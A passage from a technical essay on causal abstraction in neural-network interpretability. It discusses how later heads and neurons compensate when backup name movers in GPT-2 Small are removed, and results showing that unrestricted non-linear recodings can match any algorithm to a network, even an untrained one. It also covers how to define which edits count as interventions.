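For one neuron in Gemma 2 9B on true statements, "own" is −0.33 and γ is −0.73:

| Dose | Contribution to the correct verdict |
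|---|---|
| 1 (no edit) | −1.06 |
| 0 | −0.33 |
| −1 | 0.40 |

In the unedited model, this neuron works against the correct verdict. As the signal from the core neurons weakens, the neuron opposes the verdict less and eventually supports it. Its dependence on that signal is the same throughout, though someone who compared only the unedited model with the model after a removal might conclude that the neuron had switched on to compensate.

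Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero. Of these, 52, like the one above, opposed the core neurons, and 16 reinforced them. Lines fitted to three doses explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variation at two doses in between, depending on the model. However, curves predicted the values at those doses better than lines, and the lines failed at doses beyond −1. The evidence for a steady dependence is therefore stronger than the evidence for a linear one. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation that was checked.

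The dose scale also helps explain why removals give such varied results. Zeroing the same neuron on every prompt produces interventions of very different sizes. Suppose a core neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to 2 removes the difference between the statements, but setting it to 0 is a dose of −2, well past its value on the false statement. If the two values were 5 and 4, setting the neuron to 0 would be a dose of −9.

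Replacing a value with its average has the same problem to a lesser degree. For one name-mover head in GPT-2 Small, it gave a dose outside the range −1 to 1 on 40 per cent of prompt pairs.

### Compensation without a removal

Other recent work suggests that parts of a network correct one another even when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to write partly in the opposite direction to the previous layer. The average cosine between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, so if both contributions have the same length, the second removes about a fifth of the first.

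The pattern emerged only later in training. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction accordingly. A layer that corrects the previous layer's output on ordinary inputs will correct it less if someone removes part of that output. Some of what looks like a special response to damage may therefore be this normal behaviour.

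### Adding the missing arrow

On one reading of these results, modularity fails only because the high-level model omits a causal arrow. In the example with two heads, replacing H₂ = 0 with H₂ = max(0, x − H₁) adds an arrow from H₁ to H₂ and makes every prediction in the table correct.

On another reading, a role no longer describes a separate part if the causal model needs arrows to it from many other heads. If researchers can't predict what a head will do without knowing what a dozen others are doing, the role belongs to the whole group.

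The Gemma neuron supports the first reading, because it already depended on the core neurons before the removal. The name movers in GPT-2 Small also support it. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three name movers. The margin between the names fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backup heads at their ordinary outputs during the removal, in effect cutting the arrows leading into them, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

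These arrows also seem to come from the name movers in particular. Gong and colleagues rank heads by how much their importance grows after other heads are removed. When they removed the name movers, their method ranked a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, it did so only 40 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. If the backups responded to damage in general, they should have ranked high after the other removals too.

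Finding such an arrow requires an intervention on the earlier head. Suppose that a third head in the example, H₃, is always 0, even when H₁ is removed. On ordinary runs, H₂ and H₃ have the same value, and removing either has no effect on the output. Gong and colleagues prove that scores based on each head's behaviour in the intact network can't distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant head. Removing H₁ reveals the difference. They also describe 2025 work by Chen and colleagues, who found that standard methods can miss redundant paths and combined two kinds of patching to recover them.

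The method of Gong and colleagues has weaker support outside GPT-2 Small's name movers. Its ranking agreed with the measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on several mechanisms, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues used the method to choose heads that help continue repeated sequences. Adding these heads to an incomplete description improved it more than adding random heads did, but they beat the next most obvious heads for the task in only five of the eight models.

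### Arrows among the name movers

Ahmad and colleagues also used graded edits on two of the three name movers, both in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. They measured the response of ten heads in the two layers above. Seven had a clear and roughly linear response, and all seven opposed the name movers. These are some of the slopes, where L10H7 means head 7 of layer 10:

| Head | Role on these sentences | Slope |
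|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Lowers the score of the correct name | −0.886 |
| L11H2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 |
| L10H2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.055 |
| L11H10 | Lowers the score of the correct name | −0.035, unclear |
| L10H1 | Backup name mover | −0.004, unclear |

L11H10 responds to the name movers largely through L10H7, but the causal model had no arrow between L10H7 and L11H10. When L10H7 was free to change, L11H10 looked like an exception because L11H10's contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed. When Ahmad and colleagues edited L10H7 together with the name movers, L11H10's response became almost a straight line, and its slope nearly quadrupled.

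Two of the heads that Wang and colleagues listed as backups are in layer 9, as are two of the three name movers. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so these backups cannot respond to those name movers. They also cannot respond to the third name mover, which is in a later layer. Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their influence after the name movers were removed, not by how much that influence had grown. The two layer 9 backups may have had about the same influence before the removal, in which case a causal model needs no arrow to them from the name movers.

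### Roles that mention other heads

A better description of a head's role can sometimes replace several arrows in a causal model. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied L10H7 across a large sample of web text in *Copy Suppression*. They found that if earlier parts of the network predict a token that already appears in the text, L10H7 attends to that token and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". When they deleted everything else the head does, 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

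This role also explains the effect of removing the name movers. There is then less of a prediction to suppress, so "lowers the score of the correct name" is no longer an accurate description, but "lowers repeated tokens that earlier parts predict" still is. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 and L11H10 together accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation for their removal.

The high-level model could include a variable P for the network's current prediction, with arrows from each name mover to P and from P to each later head. If three name movers affected ten later heads directly, the model would need 30 arrows. With P in between, it would need only 13.

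P doesn't work for the backup heads. McDougall and colleagues found that these heads attend less to a name when the name movers copy it, so removing the name movers makes the backup heads attend to it more. But most backup heads responded in much the same way when the researchers passed on only the part of the change in the name movers' output that lay outside the direction for the correct name, so they must be responding mainly to something else in that output.

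Adding an arrow from a name mover head to a backup head is not enough if the name mover's high-level variable leaves out information that affects the backup head. Suppose the variable records only which name the name mover copies. Two outputs that copy "Mary" could then affect the backup head differently, so the variable would lack definite effects. The researcher would have to change the abstraction map as well as the graph.

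### How many arrows a repaired graph needs

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each head can affect every head in later layers, so there are 9,504 possible arrows. The tests on the name movers suggest that this task needs only a few of them. If we treat the two edited name movers as one variable, there are seven clear arrows from it to later heads, plus one from L10H7 to L11H10. The arrow to L10H7 is about seven times as strong as the next strongest of the seven, so a model with that arrow alone would capture much of the response.

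However, that count depends on the method. When Ahmad and colleagues used a different baseline, all ten later heads passed their test. Six of these heads are in layer 10 and four are in layer 11, so there are 24 possible arrows from layer 10 to layer 11. Only the one from L10H7 to L11H10 was examined closely.

There are probably many more arrows from heads to neurons. Rushing and Nanda removed a head in Pythia-160M, a small model, and listed the ten last-layer neurons that compensated most on each token. No neuron appeared in more than 16 per cent of these lists, so filling ten places per token took at least 63 different neurons. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that about 40 per cent of last-layer neurons respond at least slightly to such removals, which would be more than 1,200 neurons in this model.

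The 68 clear slopes in the experiments with true and false statements support the same conclusion. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 candidate neurons because their weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth. Each model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. Most of the candidates needed an arrow from the core neurons, but nobody knows how many of the other neurons need one.

A causal graph can have many arrows and still be modular. A head with 50 causes can have an equation that stays fixed under every intervention, and researchers can still overwrite its output without intervening on the other heads. The second reading is therefore an objection to calling the description high-level, since the graph may be nearly as complicated as the network.

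The equations could also become complicated, because if a head responds to k others, each either present or removed, its equation may have to cover 2ᵏ cases, which is 8 for three name movers and 1,024 for ten heads. In the models with two core neurons, small edits to both at once moved the later neurons by more than the sum of the separate effects, so slopes for single edits do not fully predict the joint result. If the effects added up, k slopes would be enough.

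So far, the first reading fits the name movers fairly well, as long as the high-level variables carry the right information. The second reading better fits compensation on general text, because many neurons take part and which ones do varies by prompt. A graph of all these neurons would be accurate but hard to use. A graph made for one kind of sentence might leave out arrows that matter for another.

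The name movers may also be an unusually easy case, because they are in GPT-2, where Patrawala and colleagues did not find layers systematically correcting their predecessors. They did find this in most of the newer model families. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so a causal model of it could have 1,024 arrows between the heads of each pair of neighbouring layers, or 31,744 in total, not counting MLPs. Patrawala and colleagues measured whole layers, so we don't know how many of these arrows the corrections would require.

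## Whether a modular model can be found for any network

Adding arrows and changing the abstraction map made the backup heads easier to predict. But researchers who can keep changing the variables, arrows and map until the equations hold might find a modular high-level model of any network, even one that has learned nothing. Several recent results make this a serious worry. Each has drawn replies, some based on evidence and others on argument alone.

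### Recoding a network's state

As mentioned earlier, Geiger and colleagues prove that any one-to-one recoding of a network's state gives another causal model. The equation for each new variable comes from three steps:

1. Translate the new variables' values back into activations.
2. Apply all the network's original equations once.
3. Translate the results into the new variables, and read off the one in question.

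Setting a variable in the new model corresponds to an edit to the network that applies the original equations, translates the results into the new variables, overwrites the chosen variable and translates everything back. The two translations undo each other, so a state satisfies the edited network's equations exactly when its translation satisfies the new model's equations with that variable set. Every such intervention therefore commutes with the translation, for any invertible recoding.

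For example, suppose a network computes a = 1 and b = a + 1, and we recode its state as s = a + b and d = a − b. The three steps give

s = 2 + (s + d)/2

d = −(s + d)/2

The only solution is s = 3 and d = −1, which correctly corresponds to a = 1 and b = 2. The new model is modular and exact, but it is useless as an explanation because each new variable is one of its own causes. Also, do(s = 10) changes a from 1 to 3⅓, although nothing in the original network affects a, because the matching edit replaces the rule a = 1 with a = (10 − a)/2.

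*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a less obviously absurd example, using the earlier task of deciding whether (w = x) = (y = z) for two pairs of objects. One circuit computes D₁ = (w = x) but never uses it. The circuit computes the final answer D₂ directly from all four objects and outputs D₂.

Now keep D₁ but rename it B₁, and replace D₂ with B₂, which is true when D₁ and D₂ agree. B₂ then always equals (y = z), and the output is true exactly when B₁ equals B₂. The recoded circuit seems to compare each pair and then compare the results. However, setting B₁ requires changing the original rules for both D₁ and D₂, and D₂'s new rule must depend only on y, z and the chosen value of B₁.

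One reply is that a recoded model has as much detail as the original, so it isn't high-level. A high-level model has to discard information, and once it does, there may be no equation that fits, as with total cholesterol.

This reply rests on a proof, but it helps only if the recoding is limited, because an unlimited recoding can rearrange the information before any of it is discarded.

### Matching a network to any algorithm

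Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how much an unlimited recoding can do. They recode each layer separately, which rules out loops like the one above, and give each high-level variable its own group of recoded variables. They then prove that any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network, as long as the recoding can be any one-to-one function and the edits only use values that arise from real inputs or from earlier swaps. The proof needs five assumptions:

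1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues show that the second is almost certain to hold for an untrained transformer, if we ignore numerical rounding.

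A small example shows why such a match is possible. Suppose a network has two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1. Its hidden neurons are h₁ = p and h₂ = q, and it outputs 1 if h₁ is more than 0.5. In other words, it copies p. Here is a strange algorithm for the same task:

M = 1 if p and q differ, and 0 otherwise

N = q

Y = 1 if M and N differ, and 0 otherwise

We can recode the neurons with a lookup table:

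| h₁ | h₂ | M | N | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the base input is (1, 1), where M is 0, swapping in M = 1 from the source input (1, 0) makes M and N both 1. According to the table, the neurons then change to 0 and 1, and the network outputs 0, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap also agrees, because each combination of M and N appears in exactly one row, with the output the algorithm predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy is 100 per cent, even though the network's output never depends on q.

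With more complicated algorithms, swaps can create combinations that no input produces. The recoding can translate each of these combinations into activations that lead to the predicted output, because the third assumption ensures that such activations exist. The second assumption lets the recoding tell inputs apart. Sutter and colleagues call their construction a form of extreme overfitting, since it requires perfect information about both the activations and the rest of the network.

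### Scores on untrained networks

The proof shows that a suitable recoding exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn three kinds of recoding. The simplest left the neurons unchanged and searched for the best way to group them. The second applied a linear map, as in distributed alignment search. The third used an invertible neural network, which could learn complicated non-linear maps.

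They first used a small network trained on the task with two pairs of objects. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the two equalities are no longer available there as separate variables. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared. The most complex maps also scored over 80 per cent on a network with random weights. (The answer is yes or no, so guessing would score about 50.)

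A later experiment used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. The algorithm had one internal variable, for the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on untrained models of every size, even though only the two largest models learn the task with training.

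An untrained model can score well because the swaps steer its output. Its accuracy without edits is a separate measure, so requiring a network to solve the task first would exclude such models. But the theorem still covers every network that solves the task.

One algorithm for the task with pairs failed to match in practice. It copies the first object into a variable and then computes the answer. It scored about 50 per cent with all three kinds of map, even though the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. Further experiments suggested that the non-linear maps were too small to represent it.

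### Limiting the maps

An obvious reply is to allow only linear maps, which does exclude the strange algorithm above. If the base input is (0, 0), swapping in M from either (0, 1) or (1, 0) should change the output to 1, so each swap has to raise h₁ above 0.5. With a linear map, swapping in M from (1, 1) adds those two effects together, which raises h₁ above 1 and makes the output 1, whereas the algorithm predicts 0.

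There is also evidence that the scores of linear maps depend on what the model has learned in training. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model begins to learn the name task at about training step 3,000. The most complex non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model could do the task at all. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model's accuracy did. Simpler non-linear maps also reached perfect accuracy only later in training.

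The case for expecting linear variables is weaker. One argument is that later parts of a network can easily use information that a linear map can read. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that networks store everything this way. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, studied by Csordás and colleagues in 2024, that store sequences in a clearly non-linear form, but they know of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues think there is already strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly.

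Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network uses, but if they allow any map, they can find variables that it doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. They point out that researchers had the same problem with probes, which are small models trained to read information from activations. Some researchers measured how much a probe could memorise, and others reported its accuracy alongside its complexity, but they never agreed on a solution.

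In the meantime, a sensible precaution is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If it scores equally well there, the score is not evidence of anything the network learned in training. Linear maps need this check too, given the earlier result for untrained networks with very large hidden layers.

### What it takes to implement an algorithm

Philosophers have faced a version of this problem since at least the 1980s, when Hilary Putnam and later John Searle argued that simple definitions of computation make it trivial for a physical system to implement an algorithm. These definitions require only that the system's states can be paired with the algorithm's states in the right order, and such pairings are too easy to find. David Chalmers replied that the system must also have separate parts whose causal relations match those of the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues' theorem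 shows that even causal requirements do not prevent triviality if any mapping is allowed.

Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation in two steps. The first recodes the system using a map from some permitted class, and the second groups the recoded variables into high-level ones. The system implements an algorithm if the result is a constructive abstraction. Whether a network implements an algorithm therefore depends on which maps are permitted.

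They are willing to permit all of them, which means that a network that solves a task implements nearly every algorithm for it. They accept this because each match gives real control, in principle. Someone who knew the recoding could set any one of the algorithm's variables, leave the others alone, and get the predicted output. In their view, the theorem shows that implementation alone does not make an algorithm a good explanation.

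A good explanation also predicts new cases correctly. Suppose a child can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces both match or both differ. If she does this by comparing the two items in each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed with a pair of arrows that point up or down, provided she can tell them apart. If she fails, her internal variable for "same" applies to a limited set of objects at most.

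The same test applies to a network. A lookup table built for shapes and faces has no entry for arrows, but a variable the network itself uses might handle them correctly. Geiger, Harding and Icard also want explanations to predict what a system will do after further training.

This is mainly an argument about what explanations are for, but it has some empirical support. In 2025, Huang and colleagues used only linear maps and found that locating causal variables helped to predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task. For example, a variant of a question about whether a price falls between two numbers might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

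The new cases have to differ in kind from the old ones, because ordinary held-out accuracy is not enough. Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on swaps that they had not used to train them, and the untrained language models still reached 100 per cent. For modularity, the natural extension is to test new kinds of edits as well as new inputs, for instance by fitting a map to swaps of single variables and then testing it on joint swaps.

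### Thousands of explanations of one network

Even very small networks can have many explanations. Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), trained a network to compute "exactly one of p and q". The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that might compute this by itself. They tested each circuit after deleting the rest of the network.

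Researchers found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy in a network with only four possible inputs. The neurons in each circuit could be consistently read as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", in an average of 535.8 ways, giving about 45,500 explanations of the network in total.

How bad it is to have several explanations of the same network depends on how much they differ. If a neuron is high when p or q is true, we can call it an "or" gate, or a "nor" gate if we label its low value "true". Both readings make the same predictions about every edit. Choosing a different circuit is a more substantial change, because it changes which parts of the network are supposed to matter.

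Interventions can rule out some of the alternatives. As described earlier, Li and colleagues used swaps to distinguish two formulas that always give the same answer. This works only if each formula comes with a claim about where its variables are. If researchers can choose a new recoding for each formula, the swaps may no longer distinguish the formulas.

### When two interpretations are the same

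Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask when two explanations are equivalent, rather than which explanation of a network is the one correct one. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition compares whole families of circuits, so it doesn't matter that one circuit can have several interpretations.

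They also offer a test, called Congruity, that doesn't require knowing either interpretation:

1. Take two networks and make variants of each by changing parts that do not affect how it does the task.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into another's.
3. Check whether a network is closer to its own variants than to the other network.

The score is near 1 if the two families are indistinguishable and near 0 if each network is consistently closer to its own variants.

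Sun and Toneva first tried this on a case where they knew the right answer. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four procedures sorted the list, and two counted. For each procedure they made 100 transformers, all at least 96 per cent accurate. Pairs of transformers with the same procedure scored high. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting procedure averaged 0.01.

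Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the name task. Previous researchers had found that the GPT-2 models share one circuit and the Pythia models share another. The scores were mostly consistent with this finding, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. However, two Pythia models were more similar to GPT-2 models than expected, and Sun and Toneva do not know why.

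They also prove that differences in activations limit how similar two interpretations can be. If ε is the distance between the interpretations, then

ε ≥ (D − s) / (L + 1)

D is the distance between the networks' activations, measured by linear maps. The slack s is larger when the two networks' outputs differ, or when their activations are only loosely related to their outputs. L measures how sharply the activations can respond to a change in the circuit. So if D is large and s and L are small, the interpretations must differ.

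The converse is less secure. Similar activations imply similar interpretations only if the networks that implement each interpretation are also similar to one another.

The definition of equivalence rests on argument, while the test has some experimental support. Both depend on which maps are allowed. Sun and Toneva note that if every map is allowed, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues implies that nearly any circuit implements any interpretation, which makes the comparison uninformative. The test also can't show whether the shared interpretation is modular, because it never edits any of the interpretation's variables.

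### When an edit counts only if the prediction comes true

Modularity also becomes too easy to achieve if we are flexible about which edits count as interventions. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate this with a dialogue between Omar and Sofia. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B. A varies around 0 with a variance of 1, and B looks like A plus noise that also has a variance of 1. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will vary just as it did before.

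On Omar's first attempt, B still varies, so Sofia tells him he has not set it. On his second attempt, B is always 5 but A is always 1, and Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A as well. On his third attempt, B is 5 and A varies as before, and Sofia says her prediction was right.

But no result could have shown that Sofia was wrong. If B really caused A, setting B to 5 would shift A's average to 2.5, and she would have dismissed the shift as another accidental intervention on A. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if an action counts as an intervention only when its results match the model's prediction, every model that fits the undisturbed data passes every test.

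If the Aquaman swap changed the page count, interpretability researchers would make the same mistake by defending their model with the claim that the swap had accidentally intervened on the page count too.

It is surprisingly hard to write a general rule that avoids this. Jørgensen and colleagues consider four reasonable requirements:

1. If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
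2. An action can't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are on the list.
4. An action that creates dependencies the model's graph does not allow is not an intervention.

They prove that any rule that meets all four requirements is Sofia's rule, at least for actions that change something. To see why, suppose an action counts as intervention i, but its results differ from what the model predicts for i. By the fourth requirement, the results are compatible with the graph, so some intervention j in the model, perhaps on many variables at once, would produce those results. By the third, we can add j to the list without changing anything else. By the first, the action also counts as j. It then counts as two interventions with different predictions, which breaks the second requirement.

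So researchers have to give up at least one requirement. For instance, they could drop the second and count any action that fixes B at 5 as setting B, whatever else it does. Omar's second attempt would then refute Sofia's model, but it would refute the model even if A did cause B, merely because Omar had also changed A.

Another option is to count only the simplest action that has the intended effect. Suppose someone stands at one of six positions, chosen at random. Positions 1 to 3 are on the left and 4 to 6 on the right. Odd positions bring a reward, and even ones a penalty. The high-level model records only the side and predicts a two-thirds chance of a reward on the left.

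If the simplest way to go left is to choose among the three left positions at random, the model is correct. If the simplest way is to take the shortest walk, which ends at position 2, the result is always a penalty, so the model is wrong. As with the averages over realisers discussed earlier, whether the model is correct depends on a choice that the model doesn't specify.

### Fixing the interventions first

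Beckers and Halpern's definitions seem to solve the problem by deriving the intervention map ω from the abstraction map τ before any experiment. But Jørgensen and colleagues show that a valid abstraction can still turn a correct model into one that makes wrong predictions. Suppose X is a random number from 1 to 4, and τ recodes it as two bits:

| X | Y₁ | Y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
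| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

The high-level model is a τ-abstraction that treats the bits as two independent coin flips. Setting X to 1 makes both bits 0. If this counts as an intervention on Y₂ alone, the model wrongly predicts that Y₁ is still random.

The failure depends on using a different rule from the derived ω. Under ω, setting X to 1 counts as setting both bits, and the prediction is correct. The example therefore doesn't refute the derived map, but it shows that calling something a valid abstraction means little until one has said which actions count as which interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues also give an example of the reverse, in which a correct high-level model of a badly modelled system is not a τ-abstraction.

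A further objection is that abstraction defines high-level interventions in terms of low-level ones, but the low-level ones need a definition too. That seems to require a model at a still lower level, and so on without end. Those who raise this objection accept that neural networks are an exception. A network's software carries out the equations of a causal model, so there is no doubt about what it means to set a neuron to 0.

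The exception does not cover everything people do to networks. For example, developers might try to make a language model more honest by rewarding answers that people prefer, or by training it to follow written principles. The software does not determine whether these are two ways of performing the same intervention on honesty.

The researcher chooses τ even when the interventions are edits to activations. Distributed alignment search fits its recoding to make the high-level model's predictions come true, which comes close to Sofia's rule. The remedy is to freeze both maps before testing them, so that a later swap counts as an intervention whatever its result. But freezing the maps is not enough if the later swaps are too similar to those used to train them, as the perfect held-out scores on untrained networks show.
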